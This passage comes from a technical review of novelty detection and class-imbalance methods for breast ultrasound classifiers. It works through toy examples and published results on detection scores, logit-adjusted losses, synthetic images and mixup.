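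The scores can give conflicting results for the same image, as a small made-up network shows. The network has two known classes, fibroadenoma and invasive carcinoma, and an embedding of three numbers. The first two numbers are the logits for fibroadenoma and carcinoma, respectively. The final layer does not use the third number because it did not help separate the two classes in training.

The training set has six fibroadenomas, with embeddings (3.5, 0, 0), (4.5, 0, 0), (4, 0.5, 0), (4, −0.5, 0), (4, 0, 0.5) and (4, 0, −0.5). Their average is (4, 0, 0). The embeddings of six carcinomas are arranged the same way around (0, 4, 0). In each direction, the variance around the class average is 2 × 0.5²/6 = 1/12, and the covariances are zero.

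One new image shows an ordinary fibroadenoma and has the embedding (4, 0, 0), and another shows a lesion of an unseen type and has the embedding (4, 0, 3).

| Score | Ordinary fibroadenoma | Unseen lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 54.6/55.6 = 98.2% | 98.2% |
| ODIN probability at T = 1,000, without the pixel shift | 50.1% | 50.1% |
| Energy | −log 55.6 = −4.02 | −4.02 |
| Mahalanobis distance (squared) | 0 | 3² × 12 = 108 |
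| Nearest-neighbour distance, k = 3 | 0.12 | 0.63 |

Both images have logits of 4 and 0, so softmax, energy and the temperature step of ODIN give them the same scores. The pixel shift in ODIN might still separate them, because it depends on how the whole network responds to small changes in the image. The Mahalanobis distance is 108 for the unseen lesion and 3 for every training image. For the nearest-neighbour score, normalisation turns the unseen lesion's embedding from (4, 0, 3) into (0.8, 0, 0.6). The nearest training embedding is 0.51 away, and the second and third nearest are both at (1, 0, 0), 0.63 away.

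Real networks have many such directions. A final layer that turns 2,048 numbers into eight logits must ignore at least 2,040 independent directions in the embedding. TriAug uses a cosine classifier, which first scales the embedding to length 1, so a large ignored component would lower its logits. In the example, the fibroadenoma logit would fall by 20%.

High confidence on unfamiliar images also occurs in practice. Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues (2025), in *OpenMIBOOD*, trained a network to recognise instruments in videos of gallbladder surgery. Its average probability was 79.07% when it labelled known images as "grasper", but 94.04% when it gave that label to images of robotic instruments from a different operation. In retinal imaging, *Uncertainty-inspired open set learning for retinal anomaly identification* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2023) shows examples in which a standard classifier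 assigned a high probability to the wrong disease when the true one was absent from its training data.

Embedding scores also miss some unfamiliar images, because they can detect only what the embedding records. Most of the robotic instruments had embeddings near those of the graspers. Gutbrod and colleagues also found that moderate smoke in the surgical images was hard to detect, probably because the network had learned to represent the instruments and recorded little about the background. An ultrasound network might likewise discard a feature that distinguishes neuroendocrine carcinoma from other cancers if that feature did not help separate the eight known classes.

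### What k = 1000 measures in TriAug

Ye and colleagues use nearest-neighbour distance with k = 1000. They set k empirically and report no results for other values. The analysis in the rest of this subsection is not from their paper.

TriAug has about 2,730 training cases, so at most two of its eight known classes can have 1,000 or more. If each case gives one embedding, then for an image from any of the remaining classes, some of the 1,000 nearest neighbours must belong to a different class. For the smallest class, with about 28 training cases, at least 972 of them must. The score therefore measures how far the image is from the bulk of the training data, which is mostly other diagnoses. Storing two images per patient would change little, since the smallest class would still have only about 56 embeddings.

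Sun and colleagues also chose a k of 1,000 for ImageNet, but ImageNet has about 1,000 training images in each of 1,000 classes, so 1,000 neighbours are about 0.1% of the data, compared with about 37% in TriAug. When Sun and colleagues stored only 1% of the ImageNet embeddings, the best k fell to 10. For CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which have 50,000 training images each, they chose 50 and 200, or 0.1% and 0.4% of the data. The same proportions of TriAug's training set would give a k of about 3 to 11.

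A toy example with 27 training images shows how a large k can flag a tail class as unfamiliar. The training set contains 13 fibroadenomas, 12 invasive carcinomas and 2 phyllodes tumours. We use k = 10, which is 37% of the set, the same share as in TriAug. For simplicity, each new image is equally far from all the training images of a given class.

| New image | Distance to the 13 fibroadenomas | Distance to the 12 carcinomas | Distance to the 2 phyllodes tumours | Score, k = 10 | Score, k = 2 |
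|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fibroadenoma | 0.2 | 1.1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Invasive carcinoma | 1.1 | 0.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Phyllodes tumour | 0.9 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Unseen lesion | 0.7 | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

The new phyllodes tumour lies close to both phyllodes tumours in the training set. But with k = 10, its score depends on the eighth-nearest fibroadenoma and is higher than the unseen lesion's, so any threshold that flags the unseen lesion also flags the phyllodes tumour. With k = 2, a threshold of 0.5 flags only the unseen lesion.

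A small k makes the score depend on very few training images, which is risky when some are mislabelled, odd or poorly scanned. If the training set included two neuroendocrine carcinomas labelled "invasive carcinoma", a new one close to them would look familiar with k = 2, but would need eight more close neighbours with k = 10.

Another option is to set k separately for each class. For example, k could be 10% of the images in the class, rounded up, which is 3 for a class of 28 and 135 for a class of 1,343. For each class, the system would divide the image's distance to its k-th neighbour by the typical k-th-neighbour distance for images of that class, then use the smallest ratio as the score. In the toy example, if the typical distance is 0.2 in every class, the phyllodes tumour scores 0.2/0.2 = 1 and the unseen lesion scores 0.7/0.2 = 3.5. However, the typical distance is uncertain for a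 tail class. If the two phyllodes tumours in the training set were 0.8 apart, the system would accept almost any image in the region around them.

k = 1000 may still work well in TriAug. An F1 of 42.12% suggests that the known classes overlap considerably, in which case a tail image may lie well within the bulk of the data. Averaging over a wide neighbourhood also reduces noise. But TriAug could fail on the smallest class with little effect on its overall results. At the threshold that accepts 95% of known cases, the system flags about 39 of the 781 known test cases, which could include all of the roughly eight from the smallest class. A developer could check by repeating the test with k set to 1, 3, 10, 30, 100, 300 and 1,000 and counting the wrongly flagged cases in each known class.

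Another obstacle to reproducing the score is that Ye and colleagues use the same symbol for the vector in the nearest-neighbour formula and the vector to which they add eight class-frequency terms. It is therefore unclear whether they measured distances between full embeddings or between vectors of eight class outputs.

### Why comparisons of the scores disagree

Published comparisons rank the scores differently. The table gives AUROC in per cent, with a dash where a study did not include the score. The last column is the average over three near-OOD benchmarks.

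| Score | Breast ultrasound, Ye and colleagues | Retina, Anudeep and Sundaresan | Skin, Anudeep and Sundaresan | Bowel tissue, Anudeep and Sundaresan | Near-OOD average, Gutbrod and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 56.04 | 90.87 | 85.16 | 91.68 | 53.19 |
| ODIN | 57.96 | – | – | – | 54.23 |
| Energy | – | 88.13 | 83.01 | 85.10 | 48.81 |
| Mahalanobis | 60.32 | 71.50 | 68.20 | 73.08 | 78.61 |
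| Nearest neighbour | 78.06 | 69.82 | 69.90 | 72.27 | 71.58 |

On TriAug's own network, nearest neighbour beat Mahalanobis distance by almost 18 points. With more than 700 cases on each side, chance is unlikely to explain the gap. Softmax had an FPR95 of 95.96%, about the same as a random score. Ye and colleagues attribute the result to how closely known and unseen lesions resemble each other, and to nearest-neighbour distance not assuming normally distributed embeddings. Sun and colleagues found that embeddings failed a test of normality, but the test does not show how much the departure from normality harms detection.

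The comparison also understates how well softmax can do. On Ye and colleagues' baseline network, trained without augmentation, softmax reached an AUROC of 72.76% and an FPR95 of 59.74%. The full TriAug system with nearest-neighbour scoring improved on that AUROC by about 5 points, but its FPR95 was slightly worse at 61.54%. Much of the 22-point difference between softmax and nearest neighbour on the TriAug network therefore seems to come from how TriAug training changed the softmax probabilities. Ye and colleagues did not report nearest-neighbour results for the baseline network, which would have separated the effect of the score from that of the training. Since cysts probably make up most of the unseen cases, the ranking may not hold for the rare cancers.

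Anudeep and Sundaresan found nearly the reverse order with MARVEL, their network for retinal, skin and bowel tissue images. On retinal images, nearest neighbour scored 21 points lower than softmax. Class imbalance cannot explain the reversal, because the ratio in their training sets was 50 to 1, close to TriAug's 48 to 1.

One likely reason is that MARVEL was trained with everyday photographs as an extra outlier class, so its softmax has a term for "none of these", which TriAug's lacks. The softmax entry in MARVEL's comparison appears to be based on the probability of this outlier class, since it is marked as the paper's own method. If so, the two studies tested different scores under the same name. The outlier training also directly trained the logits to separate known from unfamiliar images, whereas the distance scores did not use the outlier probability.

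The test images also differed. MARVEL's overall results average five kinds of OOD input: unseen classes, corrupted images, two sets from other types of medical imaging or other conditions, and everyday photographs. The comparison of scores appears to use the same average. For retinal images, MARVEL's AUROC was 59.85% on unseen classes but above 95% on each of the other four kinds. If nearest neighbour also had 59.85% on unseen classes, it would need an average of only 72.3% on the other four to reach its overall 69.82%. The whole gap between the scores could therefore come from inputs other than unseen diseases. Nearest neighbour also had only 846 retinal training images to search, spread over 16 classes.

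Gutbrod and colleagues compared 24 scores on three benchmarks, which cover cells in tissue samples, surgical instruments and brain MRI, using networks trained without outlier images. Scores based on embeddings generally did better than those based on logits, which agrees with TriAug's result, but Mahalanobis distance beat nearest neighbour on average. Nearest neighbour did slightly better than Mahalanobis distance on brain MRI (97.66% against 96.15%) but much worse on surgical instruments (55.44% against 76.48%). A score called Residual, which measures only the part of the embedding in directions where the training images hardly vary, averaged 79.82%. It would detect the unseen lesion in the three-number example for the same reason that Mahalanobis distance does.

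The best method, with an average of 96.14%, combined Mahalanobis distances from several layers of the network, but it had an advantage because its weights were fitted on both known and OOD validation images. The network's early layers also respond to basic properties such as edges and colours, which tend to change with the equipment. The method's performance fell considerably when the cell type changed but the scanner and institution stayed the same, which is the case closest to an unseen breast lesion from the same hospital. Vasiliuk and colleagues give another reason for caution about such benchmarks. In CT and MRI, a score based on a simple histogram of image brightness beat the best of six deep-learning methods, with a mean FPR95 of 25% compared with 31%.

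Softmax outputs can still be useful without an outlier class. In the retinal study by Wang and colleagues, a purpose-built uncertainty score flagged 82.27% of the 502 images in one set of diseases absent from training. Entropy, which measures how evenly an ordinary classifier spreads its softmax probabilities, did slightly better on that set. The purpose-built score also flagged 47.55% of 3,716 images of known diseases at an early stage or with ambiguous features, so a high score can easily reflect a hard image rather than a new disease.

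The way the network learns its embedding can change how the scores rank, even on the same test images. On ImageNet, Sun and colleagues found an average AUROC of 84.37% for nearest neighbour and 86.17% for energy with an ordinary network. After training that pulled images of the same class closer together, nearest neighbour reached 90.91%. A developer therefore has to repeat the comparison on the network they will use, after any change to its loss or augmentation. All five scores can be computed from one trained model, so this takes little extra computing.

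## Losses and rebalancing for rare subtypes

The loss is the quantity that training minimises. The choice of loss affects every novelty score, because it shapes the logits and embeddings from which the system computes them. With long-tailed data, an ordinary loss favours the head classes, but developers can correct this in several ways.

### How head classes dominate training

Most classifiers use a loss called cross-entropy. For an image whose correct class is y:

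loss = −log p(y)

The loss is 0 when the network gives the correct class a probability of 1, and it grows as that probability falls. Each training image pushes the logit of its correct class up by 1 − p(y) and pushes every other logit down by p(c).

TriAug's largest known class probably has 1,919 of the 3,905 cases and its smallest has 40. At the start of training, the network gives each of the eight classes a probability of about 1/8. The 40 cases in the smallest class each push its logit up by 7/8, a total of 35, while the other 3,865 each push it down by 1/8, a total of 483. For the largest class, the totals are 1,679 up and 248 down. The network therefore learns early to favour the common diagnosis over the rare one, regardless of the image.

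### Resampling, weights and margins

Class-balanced resampling draws each class equally often. With eight classes, each image of class c has probability 1/(8n_c) of being drawn next, where n_c is the number of images in the class. In TriAug, the network would train on each case from the smallest class 48 times as often as on each case from the largest. It may then memorise the 28 or so training cases in the smallest class, while being exposed to less of the variety in the common classes.

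Class weighting leaves the sampling alone and multiplies the loss by a weight:

loss = −w_y log p(y), with w_y proportional to 1/π_y

Here π_y is the share of training cases that belong to class y. A case from the smallest class counts 48 times as much as one from the largest. Ren, Yu and colleagues (2020), in *Balanced Meta-Softmax for Long-Tailed Visual Recognition*, warn that large class weights can produce abnormally large gradients and make training unstable. Menon, Jayasumana and colleagues (2020), in *Long-Tail Learning via Logit Adjustment*, note that if the network can fit every training image perfectly, the loss can reach almost zero with any set of class weights, so the weights have little effect on the final classifier.

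Focal loss gives more weight to images that the network finds hard:

loss = −(1 − p(y))^γ log p(y)

With γ = 2, focal loss gives an image a weight of 0.01 when the model assigns the correct class a probability of 90%, and 0.81 when it assigns 10%. Any image that is hard to fit therefore gets a high weight, including a common lesion with the wrong biopsy label. When Chen and colleagues combined focal loss with class weights on breast ultrasound, accuracy was 16% on the rarest subtypes and 51% overall, compared with 70% overall for their baseline.

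Margin losses require the correct logit to beat the others by a certain amount, which is larger for rare classes. In one widely used version, the margin δ_y is proportional to π_y^(−1/4):

loss = log[1 + Σ exp(δ_y + z_c − z_y)], summed over every class c other than y

In TriAug, the margin for the smallest class would be 2.6 times the margin for the largest. The weakness is that the margin δ_y depends only on the correct class, so a rare lesion gets the same margin against another rare class as against a common one. Menon and colleagues show that this loss does not generally minimise the average of the per-class error rates, even with unlimited data.

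### Deriving the frequency correction from Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule separates the visual evidence from the class frequency, which an ordinary classifier mixes together:

P_train(c | x) = P(x | c) · π_c / P_train(x)

P(x | c) describes how typical image x is of class c. If all eight classes were equally common, each would have a share of 1/8:

P_bal(c | x) = P(x | c) · (1/8) / P_bal(x)

Dividing the first equation by the second shows that P_train(c | x) is proportional to π_c · P_bal(c | x), since the remaining factors are the same for every class. Now let the ordinary softmax of the logits represent the balanced probabilities, so that P_bal(c | x) is proportional to exp(z_c). Then:

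P_train(c | x) = π_c exp(z_c) / [π₁ exp(z₁) + … + π₈ exp(z₈)]

Because π_c exp(z_c) equals exp(z_c + log π_c), this is ordinary softmax with the logarithm of the class frequency added to each logit. The training loss is cross-entropy on the adjusted logits, and predictions at test time use the plain logits z_c.

Ren and colleagues call this Balanced Softmax. Menon and colleagues call it the logit-adjusted loss and scale the added term by a factor τ, making it τ log π_c. The loss is ordinary cross-entropy when τ is 0 and Balanced Softmax when τ is 1. Anudeep and Sundaresan combine classifiers trained with τ set to 0, 1 and 2.

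For TriAug's largest (head) class, the added term is log(1,919/3,905) = −0.71, and for its smallest (tail) class it is log(40/3,905) = −4.58. During training, the tail logit must therefore exceed the head logit by the difference, 3.87, for the two classes to be equally probable. The system drops the term at test time, so the same two logits make the tail class e^3.87 ≈ 48 times as probable as the head class.

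Suppose an image from the smallest class has a logit of 2 for that class and 0 for the largest class, and the other six classes have negligible probabilities.

| Stage | Tail logit | Head logit | Probability of tail class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training, with the frequency term | 2 − 4.58 = −2.58 | 0 − 0.71 = −0.71 | 13% |
| Test, without it | 2 | 0 | 88% |

The training loss for this image is −log 0.13 = 2.0, so training continues to raise the tail logit. Without the frequency term, the loss would be only 0.13 and the image would have little further effect on the network.

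The term also stops class frequency from shifting the logits by itself at the start of training. If all eight plain logits are equal, the smallest class has an adjusted probability of 1.02%. Its 40 cases push its logit up by a total of 39.6, and the other 3,865 cases push it down by the same total. The upward and downward totals also cancel for the largest class, but each is 976. Common lesions still have far more influence on which visual features the network learns.

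The same loss can be written as a margin loss in which the margin is log(π_c/π_y). This margin is 3.87 for a lesion from the smallest class against the largest, −3.87 in the reverse case, and 0 between two equally common classes. *A Systematic Review on Long-Tailed Learning* (2024) notes that the boundary between adjusting logits and learning margins can be unclear, and that Menon and colleagues' method could belong to both categories.

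Menon and colleagues tested the methods on long-tailed sets of everyday photographs with an imbalance ratio of 100. On CIFAR-10, the error rate averaged over classes was 27.16% with ordinary cross-entropy, 26.65% with the margin loss and 22.33% with the logit-adjusted loss. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 61.64%, 60.40% and 56.11%, in the same order.

They also tested a version that needs no retraining. The developer trains with ordinary cross-entropy and subtracts τ log π_c from each logit at test time. With τ = 1, this post-hoc adjustment gave error rates of 22.60% on CIFAR-10 and 58.24% on CIFAR-100, slightly higher than those from building the term into the loss.

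### Common mistakes and limits

A developer should not apply both versions, because the logit-adjusted loss already makes the plain logits represent balanced classes. Subtracting the frequency term from them would make the smallest class 48 times as probable as the largest when the visual evidence is equal.

Balanced Softmax can also overcorrect when combined with class-balanced resampling. Ren and colleagues show that, late in training, the combination acts like a class weight of 1/n² instead of 1/n. In TriAug, this weighting would favour the smallest class by a factor of about 2,300. *How Re-sampling Helps for Long-Tail Learning?* (2023) reports that, on CIFAR-100, adding resampling to logit adjustment raised accuracy on the rarest classes from 26.1% to 31.4% but lowered it on the most common ones from 62.4% to 48.7%.

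The probabilities also need care if a clinician will see them, because without the frequency term they are calculated as if all eight diagnoses were equally common. The lesion with an 88% probability in the example would have a probability of only 13% in a clinic with the same class frequencies as the training set. A developer can obtain probabilities for a particular clinic by adding the logarithms of that clinic's class frequencies to the plain logits.

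A network may still be biased towards some classes after the correction. *Prior2Posterior* (2024) estimates this remaining bias from the average probability the network gives each class, then divides it out. This improved the accuracy of existing methods by 0.2 to 1.7 percentage points on two large photograph collections.

A more serious limit is that the derivation assumes P(x | c) is the same in training and in use. *Long-Tail Learning with Foundation Model* (2023) argues that this assumption fails for tail classes because their few training examples do not cover the variety seen in testing. A frequency term gives the network no information about what an unusual phyllodes tumour looks like.

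The breast ultrasound results suggest that this limit matters. Chen and colleagues' baseline, which used Balanced Softmax, reached 80.68% accuracy on the most common subtypes and 0.00% on the rarest. A separate network with logit adjustment reached 6.25% on the rarest. If those subtypes have 16 and 14 test images, as their other results suggest, 6.25% corresponds to two correct images, possibly from one patient. A developer who sees 0% on the rarest subtypes should also check whether the code leaves the frequency term in at test time, which could produce the same pattern.

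### What the correction does to detection

Post-hoc adjustment changes the logits after the network has computed the embedding. It therefore changes the softmax, ODIN and energy scores but leaves Mahalanobis and nearest-neighbour distances unchanged. *Long-tailed Visual Recognition via Gaussian Clouded Logit Adjustment* (2023) criticises post-hoc methods for this reason. Making the adjustment during training changes the weights throughout the network, so it affects both groups of scores.

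The table gives a small example of how the adjustment changes the softmax score. The ratio measures how typical the image looks of the smallest class relative to the largest, and the other classes have negligible probabilities.

| Image | Ratio, smallest to largest | Novelty score before | Novelty score after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known lesion from the smallest class | 48 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |
| Unseen lesion resembling both classes equally | 1 to 1 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
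| Unseen lesion resembling the smallest class | 48 to 1 | 0.50 | 0.02 |

The adjustment corrects the first two scores, but it also makes the last lesion look familiar. No frequency correction could separate that lesion from the known one, because both give the network the same evidence.

Liu, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection on Imbalanced Data Distribution*, found both of the original errors in detectors trained on long-tailed photographs. The detectors tended to flag tail images as OOD and to accept OOD images as members of head classes. To correct this, Liu and colleagues multiply the estimated probability that an image is known by:

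β(x) = Σ γ_c(x) · p(c)/π_c, summed over the known classes

If γ_c is 1/8 for every class, β is about 12.2 for an image that TriAug's classifier confidently assigns to the smallest class and 0.25 for one it assigns to the largest. The correction makes the detector more likely to accept apparent tail lesions and less likely to accept apparent head lesions. Since a factor of 12.2 can push a probability above 1, Liu and colleagues train the network to set γ_c for each image and penalise totals above 1.

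They tested this on long-tailed CIFAR-10, using extra outlier images and a logit-adjusted loss for the classifier. The detector's AUROC was 90.06% without the correction, 89.75% with a constant γ and 92.23% with a learned one. Correcting for class frequency alone did not improve AUROC, although it lowered FPR95 slightly. The results also suggest that a logit-adjusted classifier can still leave bias in the detector. Wang and colleagues had already found that combining existing long-tail methods with existing OOD detectors did not easily solve the problem.

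The gain was modest on near-OOD images, the ones that most resembled the known classes. Adding the correction to Wang and colleagues' method raised AUROC from 84.43% to 86.61%, but FPR95 remained high at 55.51%. These experiments used photographs, so we cannot tell from them how large the effect would be for breast lesions.

### TriAug's balanced sphere loss

Ye and colleagues picture the known classes as regions of a sphere in the space of embeddings. Head classes tend to occupy larger regions, and the loss aims to make the regions more equal while keeping benign and malignant types in separate halves. It has two terms:

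balanced sphere loss = subtype loss + group loss

The subtype loss is Balanced Softmax. The network adds log π_c to the output for each class, applies softmax and computes cross-entropy for the correct subtype.

For the group loss, the network sums the same adjusted logits within each group, six for the benign classes and two for the malignant classes. It then applies softmax to the two sums and computes cross-entropy for the correct group.

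Probability theory would give a different formula. The probability that a lesion is malignant is the sum of the probabilities of invasive carcinoma (a₇) and ductal carcinoma in situ (a₈):

P(malignant) = [exp(a₇) + exp(a₈)] / [exp(a₁) + … + exp(a₈)]

Adding the logits before exponentiating multiplies the exponential terms instead of summing them, since exp(a₇ + a₈) = exp(a₇) · exp(a₈). The following example, which is not from the paper, shows the difference.

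| Quantity | Original logits | All logits lowered by 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Invasive carcinoma | 3 | 2 |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 0 | −1 |
| Each of the six benign classes | 1 | 0 |
| P(malignant), summing exponentials | 21.1/37.4 = 56% | 56% |
| P(malignant), summing logits | e³/(e³ + e⁶) = 5% | e¹/(e¹ + e⁰) = 73% |

Subtracting 1 from every logit does not change any subtype probability, but the malignancy probability computed from summed logits rises from 5% to 73%. The benign sum falls by 6 and the malignant sum by only 2, because there are six benign classes and two malignant ones.

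The frequency terms add to this effect. If all the plain logits are 0, the summed-logit formula gives a malignant probability of at least 96%, whatever the sizes of the six intermediate classes. Training can compensate by raising all the logits together, but the group loss is then lower when benign lesions have higher logits overall and malignant lesions have lower ones. Energy depends on this overall level, so known cancers could receive higher novelty scores than known benign lesions. TriAug uses nearest-neighbour distance, which does not use the logits, but the problem could affect any method that combines this loss with an energy score.

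Summing the exponentials would avoid these effects, if the code does not already do so. The subtype loss would then equal the group loss plus the loss for choosing the right subtype within the group, so adding the group loss again would count the benign/malignant decision twice.

### What grouping could do for an unseen lesion

Grouping subtypes into benign and malignant could make a missed detection less harmful. Training on these groups may teach the network features that many cancers share, such as an irregular margin. The network would then probably represent a neuroendocrine carcinoma with those features similarly to the known cancers. If the detector failed to flag it as unseen, the classifier might still call it invasive carcinoma instead of a benign lesion.

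However, the same arrangement could make detection harder, because drawing all cancers closer together may also shrink the distance from an unseen cancer to the nearest training image. Grouping also doesn't help when an unseen cancer looks benign, as in the Togolese case. The network might place it among the fibroadenomas, where it would be wrongly labelled and would not stand out as new.

Some unseen lesions do not fit the division well. Atypical hyperplasia, one of TriAug's held-out classes, is not cancer but raises the risk of it. A useful test would therefore record, for every unseen lesion, whether the detector flagged it and which group the classifier assigned it to. Ye and colleagues report no results by group.

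Their tables also do not isolate the effect of the loss. The closest comparison is between the baseline and a version with three identical branches that used ordinary augmentation. Recall rose from 27.89% to 40.77% while precision hardly changed, as one might expect from a frequency correction. But this version also differed from the baseline in its augmentation and number of branches, and its AUROC was almost 12 points lower.

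A developer could settle the question with four training runs that differ only in their loss: ordinary cross-entropy, Balanced Softmax alone, Balanced Softmax with the published group loss, and Balanced Softmax with a group loss that sums exponentials. For each run, the developer would need to measure recall for every known class and AUROC for every unseen class.

### Synthetic images for the rarest subtypes

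A loss can change how much the existing tail images count, but it cannot add new ones. Chen and colleagues add synthetic breast ultrasound images generated by a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into an image by removing the noise in small steps. The developer gives the model a subtype label, and it produces an image meant to show that subtype.

Labels alone gave poor anatomical detail in complex cases, so Chen and colleagues added a second task during training. An existing edge detector draws a sketch of each real image, and the diffusion model predicts this sketch from its internal features. The task counts more when the image contains little noise and its structure is easier to see. The model does not need sketches to generate new images.

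A second component, the sampler, sets how many synthetic images of each subtype go into a training batch, starting with two per subtype. In each epoch (one round of training), it generates three mixtures by changing the number for each subtype by −2, 0 or +2. A separate copy of the classifier trains on each mixture, and the copy with the best validation result becomes the starting point for the next epoch. The sampler also learns from the results, through reinforcement learning, to favour changes that worked well.

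The table shows accuracy in per cent on their eight known subtypes, along with the overall F1.

| Training method | F1 | All images | Common subtypes | Intermediate subtypes | Rarest subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced Softmax | 30.94 | 70.13 | 80.68 | 21.29 | 0.00 |
| Synthetic images, no sketches | 31.82 | 70.58 | 80.42 | 19.39 | 9.38 |
| The same, with fixed resampling | 29.48 | 60.58 | 67.81 | 20.17 | 31.70 |
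| The same, with the learned sampler | 34.21 | 71.22 | 81.03 | 23.42 | 15.62 |
| Synthetic images with sketches | 34.73 | 72.18 | 82.23 | 21.70 | 12.95 |
| Sketches and learned sampler | 35.23 | 72.31 | 82.14 | 28.26 | 31.25 |

Fixed resampling helped the rarest subtypes as much as the full method did, but it lowered overall accuracy by about 10 points, a loss the full method avoided. The full method's gain on the rarest subtypes is still uncertain because it rests on so few images. If the inferred class sizes are right, 31.25% corresponds to nine or ten correct images out of about 30, compared with four for the version with sketches but no learned sampler. That is a difference of five or six images, perhaps from three patients.

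The sampler also selects its mixtures using validation results, which are noisy for the smallest classes. The effect on the rarest classes would be more convincing if it held across several random patient splits.

In the published reviews of the paper by Chen and colleagues, one reviewer warned that a generator trained on imbalanced images may reproduce the imbalance. Chen and colleagues replied that the class labels and sketches reduce this bias. But a label cannot supply forms of a rare tumour that never appeared in training, and the sketches come from the same few images. Chen and colleagues measure the realism of the synthetic images with one overall score, which could be good even if the images of the rarest subtypes were poor. Reviewers also asked how much computation training requires, and the researchers acknowledged that it requires extra computation but gave no figures.

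Chen and colleagues do not report testing their method on unseen classes, so its effect on detecting them is unknown. Realistic synthetic images might help the network form a clearer region for a tail class, so that fewer images of that class are wrongly flagged as unseen. Unrealistic ones might extend that region to where unseen lesions fall, so that the network treats those lesions as known. Because many of the tail class's training images would be synthetic, the network could also learn to recognise the class by traces the generator leaves in them.

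A developer can test for these effects by comparing detection with and without the synthetic images on the same held-out diagnoses. Those diagnoses must be kept out of the training data for both the generator and the classifier. For nearest-neighbour scoring, it would also be worth comparing a reference set of only real images with one that includes synthetic images.

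## Data augmentation and the trade-off between accuracy and detection

Data augmentation means training on altered versions of the real images, such as rotated, brightened or blended ones. It usually helps a network classify known lesions. Its effect on detecting unseen lesions is harder to predict, and researchers disagree about whether classification and detection improve together.

### Do better classifiers detect unseen classes better?

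Vaze, Han and colleagues (2021) found in *Open-Set Recognition* that the networks that classified known classes most accurately tended to be the best at detecting unseen ones. They trained a small network with three methods on standard sets of digits and everyday photographs, each time holding out some of the classes. In the hardest set, the network was trained on 20 classes, and 180 others appeared only in testing. The correlation between accuracy and AUROC was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect positive linear relationship.

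Some of this correlation probably comes from the datasets. Handwritten digits are easy to classify and fairly easy to detect when unseen, while photographs are harder both to classify and to detect. A fairer comparison changes only the network. When Vaze and colleagues compared networks of several designs on ImageNet, the correlation was 0.88 for unseen classes that resembled the known ones and 0.63 for less similar classes. Among ResNets alone, it was at least 0.99 for both groups of classes. They also improved one network's training step by step, for example by training longer and using stronger augmentation, and AUROC rose along with accuracy.

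Vaze and colleagues base their explanation on calibration. A classifier is calibrated if it correctly labels 80% of the images to which it gives a probability of 80%, and likewise for every other probability. They argue that more accurate networks should be better calibrated, so a low probability from them should be a more reliable sign of an unseen class. But calibration concerns only known classes, so a well-calibrated network can still label an unseen lesion as a known class with high probability. It can also give rare known lesions a low probability.

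*EAT* (Wei, Wang and Zhang, 2023) reached the opposite conclusion on long-tailed photograph datasets, reporting that the ability to detect OOD images is "not strongly correlated" with accuracy on the known classes. The evidence is a comparison of RIDE and GLMC, two methods designed for long-tailed classification. On CIFAR-100, GLMC was 6 percentage points more accurate than RIDE (54.51% against 48.49%), but its AUROC was about 1 point lower (65.01% against 66.18%). Adding the EAT method, which trains on extra outlier images, raised GLMC's AUROC to 73.07% and lowered its accuracy to 52.30%.

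These results show that accuracy alone does not determine detection, but the two may still be related. Wei and colleagues also list five methods that train with outlier images, and across those five the correlation between accuracy and AUROC is 0.92. Ordinary training was more accurate than three of the five, but its AUROC was at least 9 points below all of them. Accuracy may therefore be a useful guide to detection among similar methods but a poor one across different kinds of training.

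Even among similar methods, higher accuracy does not reliably go with better detection in medical images. Anudeep and Sundaresan tested six methods that train with outlier images on three long-tailed datasets. The correlation between balanced accuracy and AUROC on unseen classes was 0.80 for skin lesions, −0.09 for retinal images and −0.05 for bowel tissue. On the retinal images, EAT had the lowest balanced accuracy (13.68%) and the second-highest AUROC (58.67%). Six methods are too few to estimate a correlation precisely, and the paper lists melanoma as both a known and an unseen skin class, which may be a misprint. Still, their own method, MARVEL, came first on both measures in all three datasets, so developers do not always have to sacrifice accuracy for detection, or the reverse.

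### How mixup works

Zhang, Cisse and colleagues (2017), in *mixup*, proposed training on weighted averages of two images and of their labels:

x_mix = λx₁ + (1 − λ)x₂

y_mix = λy₁ + (1 − λ)y₂

Here y₁ and y₂ are lists with a 1 for the correct class and a 0 for every other class. The program picks pairs of images at random and draws a new weight λ between 0 and 1. A setting called α controls the draw. With α = 1, every value of λ is equally likely. A small α mostly gives values near 0 or 1, so one image dominates, and a large α gives values near 0.5.

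Suppose x₁ is a fibroadenoma, x₂ is an invasive carcinoma and λ is 0.7. Each pixel of the mixed image is 70% of the fibroadenoma's brightness plus 30% of the carcinoma's. The loss is:

loss = −0.7 log p(fibroadenoma) − 0.3 log p(carcinoma)

The loss is lowest, at 0.61, when the network gives the two classes probabilities of 70% and 30%. If it gives them 99% and 1%, the loss is 1.39. Mixup therefore penalises a confident answer to a mixed image and encourages the probabilities to change gradually from one class to the other.

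Mixup also makes the training images harder to memorise, because the network rarely sees the same mixture twice. On CIFAR-100, it lowered one network's error rate from 25.6% to 21.1%. When Zhang and colleagues replaced 20% of the CIFAR-10 training labels with random ones, the error at the end of training was 16.6% without mixup and 6.4% with it. Mixup could therefore be useful in breast ultrasound, where some biopsy labels are wrong. But pathologists tend to confuse particular tumour types with each other, and these errors are harder to average out than random ones.

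Mixup does not always improve accuracy. In a speech recognition test, mixup with α = 0.2 raised the error of a small network from 10.3% to 11.3%, while a larger network improved. Zhang and colleagues also found that a large α caused underfitting on ImageNet, so the network did not learn even the training data well.

Random mixing doesn't correct class imbalance either. A class with 1% of the images still gets 1% of the total label weight on average. With the class sizes inferred for TriAug, a lesion from the smallest class would be mixed with one from the largest class about 49% of the time, and with one from its own class about 1% of the time. Mixup trains the network on rare lesions in many combinations, but giving those lesions more weight still requires a frequency correction or resampling.

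### Why mixup can blur known and unseen images

In *RegMixup*, Pinto, Yang and colleagues (2022) found that mixup could improve accuracy while harming detection. They trained a network on CIFAR-10 and tested it against three sets of unfamiliar images, one of house numbers (SVHN) and two of everyday photographs. The table gives averages over five training runs, in per cent.

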